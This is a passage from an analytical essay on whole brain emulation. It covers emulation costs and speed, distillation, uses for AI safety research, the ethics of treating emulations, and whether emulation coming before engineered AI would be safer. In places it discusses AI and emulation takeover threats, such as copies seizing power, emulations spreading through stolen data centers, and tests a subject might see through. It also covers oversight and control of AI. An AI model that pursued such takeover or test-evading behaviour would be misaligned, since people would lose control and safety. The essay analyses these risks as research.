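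These costs would fall with the price of computing. If that price halved every two years, as in Hanson's growth model, an hour of emulated thinking would cost $200 in 11 to 15 years. By 2046, shortly before Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation, it would cost about $40. A breakthrough in neuroscience at that point could let emulations replace many human workers quickly. But the estimate is sensitive to the price of memory, which may fall more slowly, because memory mostly determines how many chips an emulation needs. AI would also run on the same cheaper chips.

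### Why more speed is hard to get

During each 0.1-millisecond step of the brain model, every chip has to update its neurons and exchange spikes with the others, or the parts of the brain will fall out of step. To run at $N$ times human speed, the computer has to finish each step in

$$t = \frac{100}{N}\ \text{microseconds.}$$

With 20,000 chips, each chip handles about 4.3 million neurons. At 345 operations per neuron, that is about 1.5 billion operations per step. An H100 can do about 130 trillion operations a second at reduced precision, so computing the neurons alone takes about 11 microseconds per step.

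| Speed compared with a person | Time for each step | Time left for synapses and messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100 microseconds | 89 microseconds |
| 5× | 20 microseconds | 9 microseconds |
| 10× | 10 microseconds | None |
| 100× | 1 microsecond | None |

Therefore, 20,000 chips could run the emulation at about five times human speed at most. Even that is optimistic, since the Fudan University simulation ran far slower than a brain despite using simpler neurons.

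Adding chips would help up to a point. With 40,000 chips, the arithmetic for each step would take less than 6 microseconds, which might allow ten times human speed at twice the cost. But more chips have to exchange more messages, and at 100 times human speed, sending a single message across the network would take the whole step. Programmers could ease this limit by having the chips exchange spikes less often, since a signal in the brain typically takes about a millisecond to reach the next neuron, but the chips would still have to finish each step's arithmetic within the step.

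Hanson assumes that emulations typically run at a thousand times human speed, and that cost rises in proportion to speed up to at least a million times. At a thousand times, each simulation step would last 0.1 microseconds, in which light travels only 30 meters. A data center full of today's chips couldn't run an emulation that fast. Specialized hardware packed into a much smaller space might, and Hanson assumes that emulations would use such hardware. Without it, emulated workers would have to get more done by working in parallel, which helps much less when each stage of a project depends on the last.

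### Distillation into a smaller network

Developers might avoid most of these limits by training a smaller artificial network to imitate the emulation, a process called distillation. The emulation would think and act in many situations, and the network would learn to predict what the emulation did next. AI companies already use distillation to make cheaper versions of large models.

Distillation could greatly reduce the computation needed. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that about $10^{15}$ operations a second would be enough to match what a human brain does, compared with at least $3\times10^{17}$ for the detailed model. An artificial network could also use the fast matrix circuits that a brain simulation mostly can't. A single H100 can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second on those circuits. If a distilled mind fitted on one chip, it would cost about $2 an hour and wouldn't need to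 wait for thousands of other chips. The millions of copies in Shulman's scenario and much of Hanson's economy would then be possible.

Nobody knows whether distillation could go that far. It would be easiest if the brain divided neatly into regions, because developers could then train a small network on each region's spikes, which provide a great deal of data. If they could train only on what the emulation said and did, they would get much less data from each hour. A few seconds of behavior might be fairly easy to copy. Capturing how a person's beliefs and loyalties change over ten years would be much harder, because the original emulation, who would be a person, might have to live through those years to provide the examples. At five times human speed, ten years would take two years to run and cost about $700 million.

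A distilled copy might also lose what made the emulation worth having, because it could be only a simulation of the person. Further training could make it more capable but also less like the person. It would still be an imitation of a human brain, which evolved under limits on energy and skull size that don't apply to software. AI designed for a particular job would probably do that job at lower cost.

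### Take-off with living tissue

A generally intelligent system made of living neurons would lead to a much slower take-off because no hardware overhang could build up. The tissue is the hardware, and developers can't stockpile it for a mind that doesn't exist yet. Growing it would take at least months.

After that, each system would have to learn at biological speed. If it needed about twenty years of education, as people do, a factory could make a million of them and still have no trained workers for twenty years. Developers also couldn't quickly test a hundred altered versions of the same mind, since each would have to grow and learn separately.

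The shortage of skilled workers, which disappears in Hanson's economy, would therefore remain. Developers could eventually grow more tissue systems than there are people, and the economy might then expand faster. But they would have many years of warning, unless the tissue, or an AI before it, designed a faster kind of machine.

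## What could emulations do for AI safety research?

Supporters hope that emulation would let AI safety projects copy their best people and have the copies work on alignment, the field's central problem of getting AI systems to pursue goals that people would endorse. With current chips, though, a large project would gain about as much labor as it would by hiring 250 people. Safety researchers could also use emulations to learn things they can't easily learn any other way, but most of these proposed uses involve doing things to an emulated person that would be wrong to do to anyone else.

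### Copies of trusted researchers

Emulation could create more time for safety research by running the researchers faster, whereas the usual proposals are to slow AI down or make researchers more productive. The online dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses this option. Its participants include Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and David Dalrymple, who had proposed a plan for human emulation before 2040 if money were unlimited. The idea resembles OpenAI's earlier plan for an automated alignment scientist, but an emulated scientist would start with a person's values and so might be easier to trust than a language model.

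Emulation would also let a project copy its best researcher, rather than only hire more people. It could assign fifty copies of that person to fifty problems, and all of them would already know the project.

Emulations could also check the work of AI systems. Developers often train a model by having people rate its answers, then adjusting it to give answers the raters prefer. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) lists new kinds of human feedback, and oversight that can keep up with more capable AI, among the possible benefits of emulation.

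Emulated overseers are poor value, though, because of the hardware they need. The chips that run one emulation could instead run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model. Even at five times human speed, the emulation could check only a tiny sample of what those copies wrote. Five living experts could check the same sample for about $1,000 an hour, compared with $40,000 for the emulation.

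AI is also taking over some of the research. METR found that it is still poor at designing evaluations, which is a large part of safety work, so good human judgment is still valuable there. Emulations could supply that judgment, but the optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, so they would help only if AI still lacked such judgment then.

### How much research would a lead buy?

Salamon's figure of 4,000 years of safety work assumes a four-year lead and emulations running at a thousand times human speed, a speed Salamon made conditional on there being a lot of hardware. If the emulations ran at five times human speed, about the fastest they could run on current chips, the same lead would give 20 years of work.

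A shorter lead would reduce the total proportionally. Salamon acknowledged that the leader might be only months ahead. A six-month lead at five times human speed would give two and a half years.

Running more copies of an emulation would add workers without adding calendar time. By one projection, the world will have 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, and 1 percent of them could run 50 emulations. Over four years, those emulations would do 1,000 researcher-years of work, as much as 250 living researchers would do in the same time. The chips would cost about $70 billion, while the living researchers would cost $400 million at $400,000 a year each. The project could get about four times as much work from the emulations by restarting them from a rested state whenever they got tired, but each restart would erase what they had learned since that state was saved.

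The 4,000 years also assume that safety research consists entirely of thinking. Suppose that thinking makes up a fraction $f$ of the work, and that the rest, such as training a model and waiting for the results, goes no faster. A lead of $L$ years at $s$ times human speed is then worth

$$\frac{L}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

years of research at human speed. For a four-year lead, this gives:

| Share of the work that is thinking | At 1,000 times human speed | At 5 times human speed |
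|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4,000 years | 20 years |
| 99% | 364 years | 19 years |
| 80% | 20 years | 11 years |
| 50% | 8 years | 7 years |

If a fifth of the work is waiting, even infinitely fast emulations would gain only 20 years. Much of today's safety research consists of training and testing real models, so a fifth may be too low. Emulations could choose their experiments more carefully or run several at once, but the experiments would use chips that the emulations also need. Gaining Salamon's 4,000 years would therefore require both a thousandfold speed-up and a problem that people could solve almost entirely by thinking.

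### Studying a mind from the inside

An emulation would also be a working example of human values. Researchers could record every neuron in it, which nobody can do in a living person. They could give it a chance to cheat and watch what happened in its brain as it refused. Then they could restore it to its state before the choice, switch off one circuit, and see whether it refused again. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) describes a talk in which Mineault made a similar case for virtual brains in general, since researchers could observe everything in them and repeat any experiment. If researchers found the mechanisms behind empathy or guilt, AI developers might be able to build similar ones into their systems.

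The best reason to want an emulation for research on human values is that it would be an example of a mind that cares about them. Researchers can already get a lot of information about those values from language models, and they can interview living people without destroying their brains.

Recording everything in a mind doesn't explain it. Developers can read every number inside a language model but still can't fully explain how it works, and a brain model would probably be at least as hard to explain. Research on animals and partial models would also reveal a good deal about empathy before a human emulation existed. Researchers would need to scan several people to distinguish human values from one volunteer's.

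### Testing one mind many times

Salamon suggests testing an emulated person repeatedly, restarting them from the same saved state each time. A project could test whether a researcher would take a bribe by offering one in hundreds of different ways, and the researcher would never remember the earlier offers. The project could then give the person a carefully limited role. Salamon compares the resulting institution to the Panopticon, a prison designed so that guards can watch any inmate, and acknowledges that the vision is somewhat dystopian.

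Repeated trials would provide statistical evidence of how safely an emulation behaves. If it behaves well in all of $n$ independent trials, its makers can be 95 percent confident that it would misbehave in fewer than about $3/n$ of similar trials. With 300 trials of one subjective hour each, that limit is 1 percent, and the chips cost about $2.4 million. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials and $240 million. If each trial had to last a subjective month to catch slow changes in character, the 1 percent limit would cost about $1.8 billion.

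This evidence covers only situations like those in the trials. The most important situation, in which an emulation really could seize power, is the hardest to stage. A volunteer who knew about the program would have good reason to suspect that any tempting offer was a test. AI developers have a similar problem but can run each trial far more cheaply.

The method would also make emulations easy to manipulate. Anyone with a saved copy could try many lies and threats on it, find one that worked, and use it on the version doing the job.

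### Enhancing an emulated person

The most ambitious proposal is to start with a good person and make them smarter in small steps, until they become a superintelligence that still has human values. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts much of this argument, despite its title. It treats an accurate emulation as a mostly aligned general intelligence, which could improve itself and then try to prevent other AI from killing everyone. The process would be dangerous, but according to the article, the danger is probably worth accepting if the alternative is a high risk of extinction.

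However, drugs and lack of sleep can noticeably change a person's judgment, and making someone far more intelligent would be a much larger change. Small risks also add up over many steps. If each of 20 steps had a 98 percent chance of leaving the person's values intact, the chance that all 20 did would be about 67 percent. Older versions could check newer ones, but they would have to judge the aims of a mind that could out-argue them. Safety researchers face the same problem with advanced AI, but they at least know how the AI was designed.

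The plan would also take time, during which rival developers could keep improving ordinary AI. Changing a language model is much easier than changing a brain, so the enhanced person would probably fall behind unless governments stopped the competition.

### Centuries of deliberation

Some people hope that emulations could work through questions too important to rush, such as what humanity should do with superintelligence. A thoughtful group might reach better answers if it had centuries to think instead of years, and fast emulations could do that thinking while much less time passed for everyone else. At a thousand times human speed, a century of thinking would take about five weeks. At five times human speed, it would take 20 years, and a group of 50 would use about $350 billion of computing at today's prices.

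Checking the result would be even harder. Nobody has lived for 200 years, so there would be no normal 200-year-old to compare an emulation with. An error in its update rules that was too small to notice in a month of testing could change the emulation completely over a century. The group might also become so different from the people it was deciding for that those people would have no reason to accept its conclusions.

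Emulations could avoid most of these problems by spending only a few subjective years on one technical question and then giving living experts their reasoning to check. But that is the same as using copies as researchers, with the same limits on cost and speed.

### Would an emulated person be trustworthy?

People have long experience with human minds, and a participant in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* points out that when these minds go wrong, they usually do so in familiar ways. A project could choose to emulate someone whose colleagues had known them for decades, whereas nobody has known any AI system that long.

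But that record is the biological person's, and it applies to the emulation only as far as the copy is accurate. Slightly wrong update rules could make a copy reckless within weeks. A copy that couldn't form new memories might resemble H.M., a patient who lost that ability after brain surgery. Even an accurate copy would inherit the original's vulnerability to mental illness, and software errors could add disorders that no doctor has seen.

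An emulation's circumstances could change it too. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that an emulated person would be both very powerful and cut off from humanity. Plenty of people with ordinary human values have abused much less power. At five times human speed, a week without seeing a friend would feel like five weeks. At a thousand times, a living friend would seem to take more than a quarter of an hour to say "good morning", so fast emulations would mostly talk to each other. They might also know more about their work than anyone supervising them.

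Copies of one person may also make the same mistakes. If a reviewer misses a dangerous flaw in an AI design one time in ten, three reviewers whose mistakes are independent will all miss it one time in a thousand, but three fresh copies of the same reviewer may all miss it one time in ten. Copies might also be more loyal to each other than to the project. Emulating several different people would be safer, but few projects could afford it if each additional human connectome cost tens of billions of dollars, as Schons estimates.

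Values could also change across a population of copies. According to Rao, Maria Avramidou of the University of Oxford applied evolutionary theory to this problem at the 2024 workshop. The copies that succeed in their environment will shape what later copies are like, so she recommended paying attention to what that environment rewards. For example, a project that makes more copies of whoever finishes fastest may end up with staff who cut corners.

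AI systems have practical advantages over emulations because developers can test them cheaply, retrain them when they misbehave, and study their internal workings with existing tools. An accurate emulation of a good person would probably still start out with better values than an AI whose values came only from training. But its makers could confirm its accuracy only through long, expensive tests, and by then AI developers might have learned far more about checking their own systems.

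### Imitating a person without copying the brain

Some researchers want to get part of the benefit sooner by imitating people instead of emulating them. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports ambitious technologies, has been the main forum for this idea. In May 2023, it brought thirty researchers to Oxfordshire to consider whether emulation could come soon enough to make AI safer. It concluded that this depended on AGI not arriving very soon, on a concerted effort greatly speeding up emulation, and on that effort not creating new dangers. Participants voted on project proposals, and the top three won $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000.

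Another proposal was to make a "lo-fi", or low-fidelity, copy of a mouse for about $10 million. Researchers would record video and sound throughout a mouse's life and train an artificial network to reproduce its behavior. When the mouse was two years old, they would give it and the network new tasks and compare their reactions. They would also scan the mouse's connectome to check the match. The designers hoped to copy the mouse without fully understanding its brain.

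More than sixty people attended the next workshop, in Berkeley in May 2024. Rao gives their estimates for four ways of using neuroscience to make AI safer:

| Approach | What developers would build | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-fidelity emulation | A digital brain based on detailed scans | $2 billion to $4 billion | 10 years |
| Low-fidelity emulation | A model trained on a person's behavior and brain recordings | $1 billion to $2 billion | 7 years |
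| Brain–computer interfaces | Implants that help people think or work with AI | More than $1 billion | More than 5 years |
| Prosocial AI | AI with mechanisms modeled on human empathy | $1 million | 3 years |

Rao describes these as ballpark figures on which the participants didn't all agree. The group working on low-fidelity emulation also said a comprehensive human model might take 20 years. The estimates for high-fidelity emulation look very optimistic compared with Schons's estimate of $100 billion for the first human connectome.

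Mineault estimated at the workshop that about a million hours of neural recordings would hold as much training data as a trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models learn from. He thought nearly that many hours might already exist. But recordings from different animals and instruments are hard to combine, and few of them come from people. Stanford's planned 14,000 hours of human brain recordings would be 1.4 percent of the million.

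With enough data, developers could train a model to predict a person's next brain activity the way language models predict the next word. Brain activity provides more evidence than words do about how a person reaches a decision. But the model could be powerful without being aligned. Thiergart worries in the dialogue that it might find an inhuman way to produce signals like the brain's, then behave unpredictably in situations that weren't in its training data.

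Another participant was more hopeful, suggesting that the simplest way to imitate many human responses may be to work like a human. That becomes more plausible as the tests get more varied, but language models are a reason for doubt, because they imitate a vast range of human writing and almost nobody thinks they do it by copying how a brain works. Rao's summary lists the same problem with unfamiliar situations as a risk of low-fidelity emulation, along with abuse of personal data and uncertainty about whether the model could suffer.

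People therefore can't trust a low-fidelity copy just because they trust the original. Developers would have to test whether it is safe, as they do with any other AI. Brain data might still make ordinary AI a little safer, and Thiergart and Dalrymple have proposed an experiment to test whether such data improves a language model's predictions and its fit with human preferences. The workshops have continued, and Foresight Institute (2025) presents neurotechnology as a possible defense against dangerous AI.

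### What would people owe an emulation?

Nobody has a test for consciousness, so it is uncertain whether an emulation could feel anything. In a talk reported in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg suggested assuming, as a precaution, that any emulation could have the same mental processes as the brain it copies. His *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat virtual animals, and he has said that virtual mice should get virtual painkillers.

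For human emulations the argument is stronger. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* starts from the premise that two beings can deserve different degrees of moral consideration only if some relevant difference between them explains why. An accurate emulation would have the original's memories, attachments and fears, so the difference would have to lie in what it's made of or how it came to exist. Anyone who believes that only living tissue can be conscious will think the material is a relevant difference. But if they are wrong, mistreating a conscious emulation harms a person, possibly in thousands of copies, which is much worse than wasting some computing on treating an unfeeling program kindly.

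Consent is a problem from the start because the first scans will probably destroy the volunteer's brain. *Killed by bad philosophy* compares this to surgery in which doctors cool a patient's brain to 10°C. The neurons stop communicating for an hour, and the patient meets most of the legal requirements for death. The patient then wakes up as if from ordinary anesthesia. This is a good reason to think a person can survive a complete pause in brain activity, but it doesn't show that a person can survive as a copy, since the surgical patient wakes up with the same brain.

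Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* quotes Michael Cerullo's conclusion, from the journal *Minds and Machines*, that personal identity can branch into several copies, each continuous with the original. If he is right, the volunteer survives as all of them, but if he is wrong, the scan kills the volunteer and creates someone else who remembers agreeing to it. In either case, a volunteer can hardly foresee what a thousand copies will go through, and each copy might later change its mind. A dying patient might have little to lose, but a safety project would want a healthy researcher at the height of their abilities.

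Early versions could suffer most, because engineers would probably have to run a human model repeatedly, correcting its faults each time, and some of the faulty versions might be conscious. Sandberg warned in his talk that an emulation might have a life not worth living or be unable to express its wishes. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, also quoted by Gizmodo, compared the first conscious machines to infants whom scientists had engineered to have mental disabilities and who had no representative on any ethics committee. Very short runs would limit the harm but miss faults in learning, which take weeks to appear.

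In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg recalls realizing that he was deleting a neural network when he turned off his office computer. He quickly decided that it was simpler than the bacteria he was stepping on, but that a complex enough network might be worth caring about. A human emulation would be far past that point. *Can software suffer?* (2014) summarizes the questions he thinks would follow, such as when it would be acceptable to end or revive an emulation, and what it means to end one copy while others keep running.

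How serious it is to reset a copy probably depends on how much would be lost. Resetting it by an hour resembles the amnesia that some sedatives cause. Resetting it by ten years erases friendships, beliefs and work that exist nowhere else, which is much closer to killing someone. Cost is a weak excuse for deleting an emulation, because storing its state of about 3.5 petabytes would cost roughly $70,000 a month at ordinary cloud prices, less than the cost of running it for two hours. Storage makes it possible to revive the person later, but it doesn't benefit a copy that nobody ever restarts.

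Emulations would also be unusually easy to abuse. The philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski argues that this vulnerability has received less attention than other ethical problems with emulation. Someone could steal an emulation and run it in secret, and its legal owner could edit it or slow it down until it couldn't hold a conversation with anyone outside. The safeguards that a cautious project would want, such as confinement, constant monitoring and frequent resets, would make this vulnerability worse and give an emulation good reason to resent the people in charge.

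Gizmodo lists rights that might protect emulations, including the right not to be shut down, edited or experimented on against their will, and the right to conceal their mental states. Under such rules, researchers would need an emulation's permission to run repeated trials on it or switch off its circuits. A project could still employ willing emulated researchers, but it would have to let them quit, and it would have to keep running or storing them afterward.

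## Would it be safer if emulation came first?

Developing emulation first would be safer only if emulated people reduced the danger from engineered AI by more than the danger they added. Most reasons to expect this assume that emulations would be cheap, fast and numerous, but such emulations would also be the most dangerous. The first ones would probably be too few to raise or lower the overall danger much.

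### Two transitions instead of one

The main objection, which Bostrom raised in *Superintelligence*, is that a world with emulations would probably still build engineered AI and would then have to survive the arrival of both. If engineered AI came first, people might still develop emulations later, but, as Eth summarizes the argument, they would face a serious risk only once.

Suppose that engineered AI carries a risk $a$ of a catastrophe people could never recover from, such as extinction or a permanent dictatorship. Emulation carries a risk $e$ of the same thing, and AI that arrives after emulation carries a risk $b$. Emulation first is safer only if

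$$1-(1-e)(1-b) < a, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad b < \frac{a-e}{1-e}.$$

If $a$ is 20 percent and $e$ is 5 percent, $b$ has to fall below about 15.8 percent, so emulations would have to remove about a fifth of the danger from AI to offset their own risk. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of the three risks, and other values would change the answer a lot.

| Risk from AI alone, $a$ | Cut needed if $e$ is 2% | Cut needed if $e$ is 5% | Cut needed if $e$ is 10% |
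|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 47% | 100% |
| 20% | 8% | 21% | 44% |
| 50% | 2% | 5% | 11% |

Someone who thinks AI will probably go badly should therefore accept a fairly risky emulation project in return for a small improvement, but someone who thinks AI is only as dangerous as emulation should never accept one. This fits the first condition *Superintelligence 27* gives for promoting emulation, which is pessimism about whether people can solve the AI control problem.

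The formula assumes that engineered AI always follows. Salamon also considers the possibility that AI research somehow stops for good. If emulations had a 10 percent chance of bringing that about safely, emulation first would break even in the example with $b$ as high as 17.5 percent. But someone would have to enforce a permanent halt everywhere, and a government with that much power might itself be a catastrophe.

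### What could make the later transition safer

The best-known benefit is more time to think, though with current chips a four-year lead would provide only about 7 to 20 years of research. Bostrom also argues that a new AI would be less of a shock to a world that already had many fast minds, and would be easier for its overseers to control if its abilities were closer to their own.

The overseers might also be better people than average. Eth expects early projects to choose unusually ethical volunteers, because people who want to emulate someone much more ethical than themselves would outnumber those who want to emulate someone much less ethical. Psychologists and psychiatrists could also screen the emulations for antisocial tendencies, using methods that don't exist for engineered AI.

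Eth admits that this selection might not last. Once emulations were cheap, employers would copy whoever made the most money. Hanson's forecast suggests that such workers would be smarter, more patient, more law-abiding and less prone to mistakes than most people today, which should help with AI safety. But their employers would be competing harder than companies do now, and might consider safeguards too expensive.

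Preserving someone's values may also require a more accurate copy than preserving their ability to do a job. *Superintelligence 27* includes this among Bostrom's doubts, along with the objection that humans often aren't very nice. A company could therefore have an emulation it could sell before it had one that preserved the person's values, and would have little financial reason to wait.

Better coordination is another hope. Salamon suggests that people who didn't expect to die of old age might take a longer view, and that having lived through one radical change might make them take the next more seriously. Shulman has a more specific proposal, for two countries that want to restrict a dangerous technology but don't trust each other:

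1. Each country contributes copies of people it trusts to a joint inspection team.
2. The team runs inside software that both countries can examine for tampering.
3. It inspects both countries but can send out only short, public messages, which makes it hard to hide a code in them.
4. Any member can warn the world about a violation.
5. The countries regularly return the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so they forget any military secrets they have seen.

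Human inspectors can't do the last step, so emulation really would add this benefit. But the countries would still need hardware they both trusted, and they might be able to use AI inspectors instead, at much lower cost.

Some supporters also expect societies with emulations to police their computers better, since criminals could copy themselves onto stolen machines or hold emulated people captive on private ones. The same precautions would make it harder for a hostile AI to spread. Companies might invest less in AI if emulated workers already did much of the work AI was expected to do. But if emulations made the economy grow much faster, total spending on AI could still rise.

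Nearly all these benefits require many emulations. One percent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 20. Twenty good researchers would be welcome on any safety project, but they wouldn't narrow the gap between humanity and a superintelligence much, and they seem unlikely to reduce the danger by a fifth.

### What could go wrong with emulation itself

The 5 percent in the example could come from four independent dangers of about 1.3 percent each: a group of copies seizing power, a war, theft of minds or computers, and competition that gradually removes whatever makes life worth living.

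Eth thinks the danger from emulation is small compared with the danger from AI, because billions of human-level minds already exist and none has taken over the world. The brain is also messy and therefore hard to improve quickly, so people would probably have time to stop an emulation that turned out to be dangerous. These arguments are reassuring about a single emulation, but an emulation could make a thousand loyal copies of itself, which no human can do.

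Shulman's main worry is that a ruler could find one loyal person, save a copy, and use it to staff the army, the civil service and the police. Each copy would work for a short time before a fresh one replaced it, so none would have time to develop doubts. There could be one police officer for every other resident. A dictator today depends on many people who might refuse an order, and eventually dies. An emulated ruler needn't age, which is why the careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *Whole brain emulation*, warns that emulation could lock in one set of values for a very long time.

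There are still too few chips for this. A government would need about 20 billion H100-equivalents to have one emulation watch each person in a city of a million, which is 500 times the number expected to exist at the end of 2026. If developers could distill an emulation to fit on one chip, a million chips would be enough.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies to Shulman that values are usually well aligned within a single brain or small team but much less so across a nation, and he sees no reason why copying would extend that alignment to the whole world. He also argues that constantly replacing workers with the same saved copy would slow innovation, because there may be no easy way to merge what different copies have learned, and that ordinary contracts could achieve many of the same productivity gains. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation that its life would end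 when it could no longer pay for its hardware.

These are good reasons to doubt that competition between companies would end with one group of copies ruling the world. They apply less to a government that already has power, because a police force can do a lot of harm without innovating.

Copies could also make war more likely. Shulman imagines two powers that can each destroy the other in a surprise attack, but can't prevent retaliation that would kill 90 percent of the attacker's own population. That would strongly deter ordinary people, but a group of copies that didn't mind losing individual members might accept the losses and replace them from saved versions as new hardware became available. Retaliation would still deter the group unless it was confident that enough saved copies and chip factories would survive.

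Even without a war, competition could change what people are like. If some alteration made emulations more productive but might also change their values or drive them insane, companies that refused to use it could go out of business. Salamon cites an essay by Bostrom about a world where engineers can separate job skills from the traits that normally come with them. In such a world, the economy might end up full of people who are excellent at their jobs but enjoy nothing.

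*Superintelligence 18*, from the same reading group, argues that the risks are not very large for biological humans who own investments, as long as nobody takes their property and their population doesn't grow too fast. But that argument doesn't address what happens to the emulations, who would soon be most of the population.

Reducing one of the four dangers can increase another. A single dominant group could stop the competition that erodes values, and Shulman thinks emulations might unite partly for that reason. But if the group had bad values, nobody would be left to oppose it. He suggests shaping the character of the earliest emulations through careful selection and testing, before competition has had much time to erode their values.

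### Computer security and open research

An emulation needs a computer to run on, so computer security matters to it. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could keep control of their computing power. If computing power were easy to steal, emulation would be more likely to destabilize relations between countries. Emulations that took over one data center could fill it with copies of themselves, who could then work on breaking into the next.

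Emulations would be worth stealing too. Shulman notes that they would be more tempting to steal than any software today, because businesses spend so much more on labor than on software. For now, an emulation's size would protect it. Copying 3.5 petabytes over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take more than three days, and the thief would then need about 20,000 closely connected chips to run the copy at full speed. A distilled emulation that fit on one chip would be far easier to steal and hide.

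Whether researchers should publish their work also depends on security. Eckersley and Sandberg think that openness would make emulation safer if the computers running it can be kept secure. Outsiders could then check the software for faults, and no single company or government would have a monopoly on making emulations. If computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, openness may make matters worse, because thieves could get the scans and software for free and would only need to break into enough machines. Eckersley and Sandberg lean toward the hopeful view and tentatively recommend open science and open-source software.

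Regardless of security, however, a project that publishes everything gives up the lead that was supposed to give it extra time to think. Publishing may reduce the danger from emulation by preventing a monopoly, but it would also make the later transition to AI more of a race and give AI developers any useful partial results.

Eckersley and Sandberg also conclude that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. This still makes sense in 2026: an emulation that cost $40,000 an hour would give governments years to write laws before it could replace many workers, whereas one that arrived after two more decades of cheaper chips might not. But early emulations would also be less useful against the dangers of AI, because they would be slow and few.

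They also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. The advantage is presumably variety, since if scans of many people were ready when the first model worked, the emulations would not all be copies of one person.

### Who favors emulation first

Most writers on this question accept that there would probably be two transitions. They disagree about how dangerous each would be, and about whether anyone could make emulation come first.

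Eth is the clearest supporter of emulation coming first. He argues that if emulated researchers couldn't build engineered AI safely, biological humans would be even less likely to. Salamon also thinks emulation would probably improve the odds, but is most uncertain about whether it could arrive first. Eckersley and Sandberg are more tentative than Eth but still think working toward emulation would be good policy.

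According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom concludes that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that the overall effect is unclear once a second transition is included. He questions each of the usual arguments for emulation. People understand human behavior fairly well, but they don't know how a modified emulation would behave, and engineers can try to design AI to be understandable. A slower take-off might be easier to control, but it would also make competition between several powers more likely. Eth reads him as preferring engineered AI in the end.

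One of Bostrom's conditions for promoting emulation is that we expect it to arrive at about the same time as engineered AI. Current forecasts make that unlikely. He also notes that developing advanced technology sooner might save people who would otherwise die this century. This reason for speed matters most to those who put present people ahead of future ones, and it applies to AI as much as to emulation.

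The computer scientist Stuart Russell groups emulation with other methods that guarantee people won't understand how the resulting machine works, and calls them "so obviously a bad idea" in a passage quoted in Hanson's review, *Russell's Human Compatible*. Hanson, who wrote a book on emulation, disagrees because he considers emulations basically human minds. Russell's demand that people understand how a mind works is too strict for ordinary people, who get along using laws and contracts without understanding each other's brains. It is more reasonable for minds that can copy and modify themselves, because nobody designed laws and contracts for them.

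80,000 Hours takes a middle position. It ranks emulation below its top priorities, as a problem it "sometimes" recommends working on. It is more confident that research on governing emulation could be important than that speeding up emulation would be good. It thinks the work could be extremely valuable if other forms of AI are very dangerous and the research makes emulation substantially more likely to come first. It says it knows of nobody working full time on whether to pursue emulation.

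The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose again that $a$ is 20 percent and $e$ is 5 percent, and that emulations would halve the risk from AI, so $b$ is 10 percent. The total risk with emulation first is then 14.5 percent, an improvement of 5.5 points. But a research program that raised the chance of emulation coming first by only 3 percentage points would reduce the overall risk by about 0.17 points. The program would do more harm than good if its partial results raised the risk from engineered AI from 20 percent to about 20.2 percent. Someone can therefore agree with Eth that emulation first would be safer and still oppose spending money to bring it about.

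### Would living tissue bring the same benefits?

Living-tissue systems would bring almost none of these benefits, because they don't copy a particular person. Tissue grown from a trusted scientist's cells would share her genes but not her memories, training or loyalties.

The closest comparison to a tissue system in the literature is software that models a generic human brain. Eth places such software between brain-inspired AI and the emulation of a particular person, roughly where expected safety starts to recover on his J-shaped curve. A tissue system that developed like a normal brain might acquire some ordinary human feelings. But one made of unusual regions, with electrodes for senses and software that rewarded it for finishing tasks, could be generally capable and have motives that nobody had seen before.

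The limits on speed and copying that keep living tissue from providing extra thinking time would also make it less dangerous. A thief would have to steal the tissue itself and keep it alive, and a dictator couldn't copy one loyal mind to make an army. But if living tissue did nothing to make engineered AI safer, $b$ would equal $a$, and developing tissue first would add to the total risk even if its own danger were small.

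## What if superintelligent AI comes first and then builds emulations?

If superintelligent AI comes first, it could probably help people build a human emulation within a year or two. By then, AI would do almost any job better and more cheaply than an emulated person. Emulations would matter most if governments halted AI development soon after AGI arrived, but in that case, money spent on emulation today would do little to make them available sooner.

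### What AI would speed up

AI could make it cheap to trace the brain's wiring. Efficient tracing software does roughly 1,000 operations on each of the $10^{21}$ or so voxels in a human brain scan. About 30 H100 chips could do this in a year, for around $500,000. Tracing the whole brain with the more demanding software that researchers used on a cubic millimeter of human cortex would cost about $55 million. A capable enough AI could do the proofreading too. Storage might then cost more than tracing, since keeping 10 exabytes of compressed images for a year costs $2.4 billion at ordinary cloud prices.

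AI could also design better experiments on the update rules, or replace some of those experiments with simulations. One recent simulation followed about 1,000 molecules in a dendritic spine, a tiny bump on a neuron that often holds a synapse. Simulating ten seconds of the spine's activity took about ten days on one node of a supercomputer. At that rate, simulating the minutes or hours in which a memory forms would cost $20,000 to $2 million per measurement, compared with $30 to $100 for an experiment on real neurons. But a better AI could make each simulation cheaper. It could only reduce the number of experiments on real neurons, because the cells would still take one to three months to mature.

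Much of the remaining work is physical. For expansion microscopy, technicians would divide the brain into about 1.2 million one-cubic-millimeter blocks. Each block needs 1.5 to 2.5 hours of handling and about a day and a half of chemical treatment, most of which is waiting for two rounds of gel to set. Processing a whole brain in a year would take 1,000 to 2,000 full-time workers, or robots to replace them. More robots could process more blocks at once, but they wouldn't make the gel set faster.

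A one-year scan would also need about 16,000 microscopes with improved optics, and manufacturers make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year.

### Six months at best

A rough estimate from 2026 divides the work that would follow the arrival of superintelligent AI into three stages.

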